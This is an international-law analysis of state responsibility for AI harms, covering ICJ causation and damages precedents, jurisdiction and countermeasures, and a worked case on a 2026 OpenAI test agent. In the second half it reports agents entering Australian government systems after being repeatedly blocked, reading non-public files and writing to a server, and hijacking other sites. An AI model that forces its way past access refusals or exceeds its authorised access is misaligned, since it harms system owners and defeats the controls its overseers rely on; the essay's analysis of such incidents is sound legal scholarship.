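A breach leads to compensation only if it has a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" with the damage. When a state has failed to prevent harm, judges have to consider what would have happened if it had done its duty. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia paid no compensation because the ICJ could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the massacre.

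Causation was easier to show in the Corfu Channel case because a warning would have given the British ships a chance to avoid the mines. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay £843,947, the full amount Britain had claimed for the ships and their crews, even though someone else might have laid the mines. B's best claim would therefore be a failure to warn. If A knew that a model was exploiting a particular flaw and told nobody, B could show that its engineers would have repaired the flaw within days. It would be much harder to prove that a licensing law in A would have led a regulator to find the flaw and stop the company in time.

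In its 2022 reparations judgment in *Armed Activities*, the International Court of Justice made causation easier to establish for injuries in Ituri. Uganda owed reparation for a particular injury there unless it could prove that its failures had not caused that injury. The judges refused to apply the stricter approach of *Bosnian Genocide* because that case, unlike this one, had not concerned an occupation.

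B could reasonably argue by analogy that A has at least as much control over its own territory as Uganda had over Ituri, and better access to the developer's records. But B should not rely on this analogy, because the court tied its exception to occupation. Uganda also controlled the place where the victims were, whereas the blackout happened in B.

### How the court calculated two awards

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Certain Activities* (2018) shows how closely judges can examine a small claim. Nicaragua had dug channels through a protected Costa Rican wetland, removing nearly 300 trees and clearing 6.19 hectares. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million, while Nicaragua argued that it owed no more than $188,504.

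Costa Rica claimed about $2.8 million for the lost benefits of the wetland, such as timber, carbon storage and wildlife habitat. It took many of its values from studies of other ecosystems and assumed a 50-year recovery. Nicaragua proposed $309 per hectare per year, the rate that Costa Rica pays landowners to protect habitat, for a total of at most $34,987. The court rejected both methods. It started from an alternative Nicaraguan estimate of $84,296, found that this undervalued several losses, and raised it to $120,000 without giving a formula.

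The court added $2,708.39 for restoring the wetland, $236,032.16 for expenses and $20,150.04 in interest, for a total of $378,890.59. Costa Rica recovered the cost of a United Nations satellite report on the damage, but not of two other satellite images, because their invoices did not identify the area covered. The court also refused to reimburse the regular salaries of officials who dealt with the incursion. After an AI intrusion, B could therefore recover the cost of outside investigators more easily than that of its own security staff.

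In the Uganda case the sums were far larger and the evidence much weaker. The table compares the Congo's final claim with the award.

| Type of damage | Claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | $4,350 million | $225 million |
| Damage to property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1,044 million | $60 million |
| Damage to the wider economy | $5,714 million | None |

The award of $325 million was just under 3 per cent of the $11.3 billion in the table. The Congo attributed 180,000 civilian deaths to Uganda but had few documents to support this. One court-appointed expert estimated 3.2 million excess deaths from the conflict but could not attribute them to a single cause. Another counted 14,663 direct civilian deaths, using a database that relied mainly on press and NGO reports and almost certainly missed some. The judges concluded from this count and United Nations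 reports that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths.

They then awarded a global sum for each category instead of valuing each injury separately. The court can do this in exceptional cases, when a breach has clearly caused injury but the evidence does not allow a precise valuation. This could help a state whose citizens had suffered thousands of small losses from AI-assisted fraud, although the Congo's result suggests that weak evidence would greatly reduce the award.

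The judges rejected the claim for damage to the wider economy because showing an uninterrupted chain of events from the invasion to the losses was not enough. B would probably do better to claim for ruined equipment and emergency hospital care than for slower economic growth after the blackout.

In both judgments, the court repeated that compensation must not be punitive. Weil's proposal for punitive damages therefore has no equivalent in disputes between states. If a state can't prove that a breach caused damage, it normally receives only a declaration that the breach occurred. Nicaragua received such a declaration in 2015, after Costa Rica failed to assess the environmental impact of its road.

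### Consent to the court's jurisdiction

The ICJ needs the consent of both states to hear a dispute. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, or join a treaty that lets its parties sue one another over its meaning. A state can also accept the court's jurisdiction in advance through a general declaration, which binds it towards other states that have made one. About 75 states have made such a declaration, many with exceptions.

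Neither the United States nor China has a declaration in force accepting the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the contras. In 2018 it announced that it would leave two treaties under which Iran and Palestine had sued it. China's government declined in 1972 to recognise its predecessor's declaration and has never made its own. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, accepts the court's jurisdiction, with exceptions.

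Treaties that cover AI incidents are unlikely to fill this gap. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime lets parties take a dispute to the ICJ only if they agree. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which binds both the United States and China, lets a state complain to the council of the UN's aviation agency and appeal the decision to the ICJ. B might therefore obtain a ruling if an AI agent had disrupted air traffic in breach of that convention, but not if it had shut down a power grid.

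Even a government that generally accepts the court may contest a particular case. In September 2026 Germany argued that the court had no jurisdiction over Nicaragua's claim that German support for Israel had facilitated genocide in Gaza, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). B also cannot always avoid the problem by suing another state involved, such as the one where the company's data centre is. Since the Monetary Gold case of 1954, the ICJ has refused to decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented.

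### Who may bring the claim

B has standing to sue over its own power grid because it is the injured state. If the agent had harmed only a private company incorporated in B, B could take up the company's claim, but the company would normally have to try A's courts first. That could take years, particularly if A's law on AI is unsettled.

A state that has suffered no injury may sue over the breach of a duty owed to all states or to all parties to a treaty. In 2022 the ICJ allowed The Gambia to continue its case against Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in compliance. An uninjured state can ask the court to order an end to the breach and seek reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

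The ICJ's climate opinion treats the customary duty to protect the climate as one owed to all. If Druzin and colleagues are right that states must reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, that duty would plausibly be owed to all as well, but no international court has yet recognised such a duty. Even a state with clear standing could not sue the United States without a basis for jurisdiction, which requires US consent.

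### Asking for an advisory opinion

The ICJ can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states whose conduct is in question. A single government cannot request one, as Verfassungsblog notes in discussing Vanuatu's climate campaign. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council can ask any legal question, while UN agencies can ask only about matters within their own field. In 1996 the ICJ refused to answer the World Health Organization's question on the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's field, although it answered the General Assembly's.

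The General Assembly requested the climate opinion on 29 March 2023, in a resolution that 132 states co-sponsored. Governments and organisations filed 91 written statements by the spring of 2024 and commented on one another's arguments that summer. The court held hearings from 2 to 13 December 2024 and delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months after the request. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) calls the level of participation record-breaking.

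As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally proposed requesting an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice. A suitable question might be what states must do to prevent AI developed on their territory from seriously harming other countries. The United States and China could vote against the request in the General Assembly but could not veto it. If the Assembly adopted a request in January 2027 and the court took as long as it did over climate change, the opinion would come in about May 2029, when the models in question would be long out of date.

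The court might also answer a different question from the one that campaigners had in mind. ESIL's *In a general manner* recounts Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf's complaint that his colleagues had reformulated the climate request, which was meant to address the consequences for states that had harmed more vulnerable ones. The climate opinion is not binding, but Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, reports that the General Assembly called on all states in May 2026 to comply with it. Earlier drafts of the Assembly's resolution had gone further, proposing an international register of climate harm and possibly a new mechanism for reparation claims, according to ICLRC, a Russian research centre.

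### Countermeasures

If no court can hear the case, B may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts allowed in response to another state's breach. For example, B could suspend its duties to A under a trade agreement until A regulated the company. Under the 2001 Articles, B must first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate to the injury and reversible where possible, and it must end once A complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

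B's main risk is that it must judge for itself whether A has committed a breach. If B disabled the company's servers in A and a tribunal later found that A had taken reasonable care, B could not justify its action as a countermeasure, because A would have committed no breach. B could instead plead necessity, which requires no breach by A, but it would have to show that disabling the servers was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Banning the company's products would be safer, provided no treaty forbids it.

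Countermeasures also favour powerful states. If a small country that depends on American cloud services suspended cooperation, it would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States. Estonia has argued that other states may join an injured state in countermeasures against a cyber operation, but France has rejected this, and the 2001 Articles leave the question open.

### Compliance without a court

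These obstacles have led some scholars to doubt whether the law of state responsibility still works. *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (Friškovec, 2026) summarises a symposium on whether this body of law is in crisis. Some contributors criticised its failure to deal with private actors, while others focused on unclear causation or vaguely worded duties. All of these problems would affect a claim against A. However, not all the contributors were pessimistic.

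A common reply, made by the American lawyer Louis Henkin in *How Nations Behave* (1968), is that most states obey most international law without a court ordering them to. Governments comply because they want other governments to keep their promises, and officials follow established rules as part of their ordinary work. Even contested judgments can be effective. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica in full more than three weeks before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net. A Ugandan ministry rejected the findings against its army, as Business Focus reports, but Africanews' *Uganda pays DRC $65m in first installment of war reparations* (2022) confirms that the government paid the first of five instalments.

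Henkin's argument is most convincing for rules whose breach is easy to recognise, such as diplomatic immunity. A government can sincerely believe that it is exercising due diligence over AI while doing very little, because nobody has settled what the duty requires. Other governments would be more likely to get results by asking for something specific, such as a warning within 24 hours of discovering that an AI agent has entered a foreign system.

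## A worked case: OpenAI's agents in Australian government systems, 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into an Australian government website and read non-public files. ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) describes the incident as probably the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. The case resembles the example of State A and State B, where the United States is the state hosting the developer and Australia is the victim, except that the agent did very little damage.

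### The intrusion and the late warning

*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent ran on an internal model without the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, after the portal had repeatedly blocked it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (*Press conference*, 2026).

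OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing old test runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI then took another 30 days to warn Australia. The company said it had wanted to establish the facts first, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

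OpenAI emailed its warning on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Albanese complained that OpenAI had used "just the public mailbox". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes the address as one for cybersecurity tips from the public. That makes the choice a little less careless than it first sounded, but OpenAI had staff and lobbyists in Australia who could have telephoned a minister. Officials were also slow. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days.

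Albanese told the public about the incident on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. OpenAI apologised on 29 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and named four affected agencies. The table combines Stanciuc's report with the documents tabled in parliament.

| Agency | What OpenAI's models reached | Date of OpenAI's notice |
|---|---|---|
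| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Public and non-public files, including parts of internal program files and settings | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Survey totals | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings and logs | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Data that appear to have been public | 24 September |

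OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agent reached patient records. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the Medicare data as "aggregated medical statistics". The accounts differ on other details. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to login credentials, but Stanciuc writes that the agent took some. Stanciuc's account followed OpenAI's fuller statement and may reflect what the company had learned after sending the email. Marles also said that nothing had compromised the system, although Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server.

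The government says the portal holds only non-sensitive statistics, but some press accounts made the intrusion sound worse. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, and the subheading of *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall) refers to "health care records".

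OpenAI later disclosed another incident, at the New South Wales national parks service. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth government site.

The Australian incident was one of several that year. Van Benthem's October analysis for EJIL: Talk! also mentions the July break-in at Hugging Face and a German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other AI agents. By 9 September, Anthropic had reported four intrusions by its models. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any unauthorised access to the country's government systems. It could not say whether customers had used its models to gain such access.

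### Whether the harm was serious enough

The Martens Clause does not apply, because the intrusion had nothing to do with an armed conflict. The intrusion also cannot be attributed to the United States. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nobody suggests Washington ordered it, and OpenAI is a private company that was doing its own research. Australia would therefore have to argue that the United States failed to supervise OpenAI with due diligence.

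The first difficulty would be showing enough harm. The Tallinn Manual's rule requires "serious adverse consequences", and reading health statistics does not meet that standard. Australian ministers have weakened any argument that it does. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor.

The response did cost something. Services Australia had to investigate and repair the portal, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the forensic work. But when Stone asked how much it had cost, nobody could give a figure. Adding the intrusions together, using the reasoning on cumulative harm in the ICJ's climate opinion, would not help Australia much, because the known effects at the other Australian agencies were also small.

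Australia would have a better argument if it focused on the risk instead of the result, as in the dispute over Costa Rica's road. It could argue that running an agent on the live internet without the usual safeguards carried a risk of significant harm, wherever the agent went. This agent was looking for spending figures and wrote files to a government server. An agent that did the same in a hospital's systems could do real damage.

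This argument is plausible, but a court would have to extend the duty to assess risks from environmental harm to harm done through software.

The Corfu Channel duty applies even without significant harm, but Australia would have to identify a right that the intrusion violated and prove that the United States knew or should have known about the intrusion.

### What the United States knew and could have done

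There is no public evidence that American officials knew of the Medicare intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI did not know, and Services Australia apparently did not notice either, which makes it harder to argue that the American government should have known.

There were warning signs inside OpenAI. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees complained, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring tests properly, and that their warnings were ignored. The German hijacking also came before the Medicare intrusion or at about the same time. But the press did not report the complaints or the hijacking until September, and a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's knowledge.

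If only the Corfu Channel duty applied, the United States was probably not in breach in June. Australia could reply that the United States did not know because it had not asked. But the duty to keep looking for hazards comes from the Articles on Prevention, which a court would first have to extend to software.

The United States would have more trouble arguing that nothing could have been done. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. The company also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. If OpenAI could make these changes within weeks, a regulator could have required them before the tests.

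No federal statute required such measures, but the arbitrators in the *Alabama* case rejected a similar excuse from Britain. It is still unclear whether it was reasonable to expect such a requirement in June 2026, when no government is known to have required AI tests to use stored web pages.

### A second incident after the warning

If another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system during a similar test in 2027, the United States could no longer say it had no reason to expect this. The Hugging Face break-in was public from July, and Albanese described the Medicare intrusion to the world's press in September. According to Smalley and Greig, agents had also tried to get into the US Department of Education's website over the summer, so American officials had their own reason to investigate.

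This knowledge would concern one company and one kind of test, so it would be much more specific than a general awareness that AI makes mistakes, and closer to Albania's knowledge of a particular minefield. The United States said in 2021 that a state must take reasonable steps once another state notifies it of harmful activity. That statement would also apply if Australia had notified the United States.

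A careful government would check whether OpenAI's new controls worked, though Washington might answer that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. Stone reports that OpenAI paused some work with its most capable models while it validated controls, which suggests that it had doubts too. Aviv Nahum, the head of a security company, told Smalley and Greig that containment needs independent enforcement. An inspection or an outside test would be a reasonable minimum after a known failure.

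So the answer on knowledge changes, and probably the answer on reasonable measures too, but the answer on harm does not. If the second agent also read only statistics, Australia would still struggle to meet the Tallinn threshold for harm.

The date of the access matters here, not the date OpenAI disclosed it. The four intrusions that OpenAI named in September all took place in June, before the warning, even though Australia learned about them one after another.

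### Sovereignty without intent

Sovereignty is the obvious right for Australia to invoke under the Corfu Channel duty. The duty to respect sovereignty binds only states, so a lawyer would ask whether the intrusion would have violated Australia's sovereignty if American officials, rather than OpenAI's agents, had carried it out.

Van Benthem takes two possible grounds from the Tallinn Manual: infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and interference with or usurpation of inherently governmental functions. Unlike the defensive system in her example, OpenAI's agent was run by a company, but nobody intended the interference in either case.

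To assess violations of territorial integrity, the Tallinn experts looked mainly at physical damage and loss of function. The Medicare portal suffered neither, as far as anyone has reported. France is stricter and holds that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems may be a violation by itself. On that view, Australia would have a fairly good claim.

The second ground is weak. The Tallinn experts' examples include elections, tax collection and the delivery of social services. Paying Medicare benefits would presumably qualify, but the agent entered a separate system that only publishes figures about those benefits, and nothing suggests it stopped a payment.

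Van Benthem assumes for her analysis that respect for sovereignty is a binding rule, but acknowledges that states still debate this. The United Kingdom does not accept it as a separate rule for cyber operations. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, attributes the disagreement to a trade-off, in which a rule against intrusions protects a state's own networks but also limits what that state can do in other countries' networks. Australia has an intelligence agency that operates in foreign networks, so a strict rule could restrict its own operations.

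Van Benthem also asks whether a breach requires intent. If it does, the claim fails, because neither OpenAI nor the US government wanted the agent to enter the portal. If it does not, a court would need another test. According to internationallaw.blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), international law increasingly relies on objective criteria such as effects, causation and foreseeability. That approach seems better suited to AI, since otherwise a state could escape responsibility by letting software make the decisions. In this case, however, a court taking that approach would look at the effects, which were slight. Australia's claim is therefore weak whether or not intent is required, unless the court also accepted that unauthorised entry is enough for a breach.

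### What precaution would have required

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration would have required nothing if applied directly, because the harm was neither environmental nor "serious or irreversible". The 2011 seabed opinion is more useful because it requires action on "plausible indications of potential risks".

The employees' complaints would count as such indications before 18 June, and so would the German hijacking if OpenAI already knew of it. Even without proof that its agents would enter a government's systems, a precautionary developer would have asked before each test what the agent might do if a website refused its requests, and limited the agent's access until it had an answer.

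Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggests the even simpler measure of "disconnecting the computer it is running on from the internet" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But OpenAI was testing how well the model could do research online, which requires web pages. Using stored copies of web pages is a reasonable compromise. The test would be less realistic because some pages would be missing or out of date, but an agent that reads only copies cannot change anything on a foreign server.

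For the US government, precaution would have meant requiring something of this kind, along with prompt reports of failures. It would not have justified banning tests of agents. The known risk in June was unauthorised access to other people's computers, and OpenAI's later changes suggest that measures much less burdensome than a ban would have reduced it.

### With a rule like Article VI

If the United States and Australia had joined an AI treaty modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, OpenAI's conduct would count as conduct of the United States. Australia would still have to show that this conduct broke a rule binding on states, which would again depend on the uncertain law on sovereignty.

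The treaty's duty of "authorization and continuing supervision" would change the result more. The United States had no federal licensing system for AI developers, so it would have been in breach before the agent reached the portal, and Australia could have complained without proving any harm.

Compensation would still be small. Australia might recover part of the extra cost of its response, as Canada did after Cosmos 954, but it would first have to calculate that cost.

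Attribution would also have changed whom Australia complained to. China directed its complaint about Starlink at the United States, through the UN, whereas Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### Charges against the company

Australian experts focused on criminal law. Walsh told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should answer for what happened. Dana McKay of RMIT University warned that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent.

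Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, identified unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data as a possible federal offence, but did not say that OpenAI had committed it. Because an agent has no legal personality, a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the necessary intention or knowledge. Hattie thought this would be "very difficult" if the agent had acted in ways its operator did not foresee. The same problem has made American computer-misuse law hard to apply to such agents.

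Albanese said at first that there would "obviously be legal consequences". The government set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police. No charges had been publicly reported by early December 2026. When a journalist asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

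That day the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies. Grounds for a penalty would include breaching mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of a model and failing to notify the government "rapidly" of a cybersecurity incident. The legislation is due in 2027. Under such a law, OpenAI's failure to notify the government for 30 days would have been the easiest breach to prove, because a regulator would only need to show how long the company waited.

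The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would hold developers directly to a standard much like due diligence, and prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone wanted the agent to break in. In the June case, they could point to the missing safeguards and the live internet connection. They might still have to argue about whether reading statistics is harmful enough for the offence to apply.

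*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He promised that OpenAI would report future breaches immediately, even with partial information, and review tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. These commitments are voluntary, and Australia cannot legally enforce them until its own legislation is in force.

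### Whether Australia invoked international law

Australia does not appear to have invoked international law. It has not publicly accused the United States of breaching due diligence or violating Australian sovereignty, nor has it publicly asked for reparation. Albanese spoke of Australian offences, Australian standards and a parliamentary inquiry. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) describes his speech to the UN a day after the disclosure, in which he urged countries to put aside their differences and tackle problems such as AI together. The government has not released the full review, so any legal advice in it remains confidential.

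Politics explains much of this. The United States is Australia's closest military ally, and Pearlman writes that the Australian government wants American AI companies to invest there. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied opinion on autonomous weapons, told Hall that the two sides should be able to work it out because "Australia wants OpenAI to be there".

Australia also had little legal reason to try. Its published position does not make clear whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace, the harm was small, and the ICJ could not hear the case without American consent. Domestic law offered more leverage because OpenAI has staff in Australia and wants to do business there.

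Under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, a formal apology is one way for a state to make amends for a wrong that money cannot repair. The apology Australia received came from a company, so it does not show what the United States owed Australia. Australia could still send the United States a formal note describing the June intrusions and asking what it has done to prevent more. The note would not have to allege a breach, and it would make ignorance a much weaker defence for the United States if there were further intrusions.
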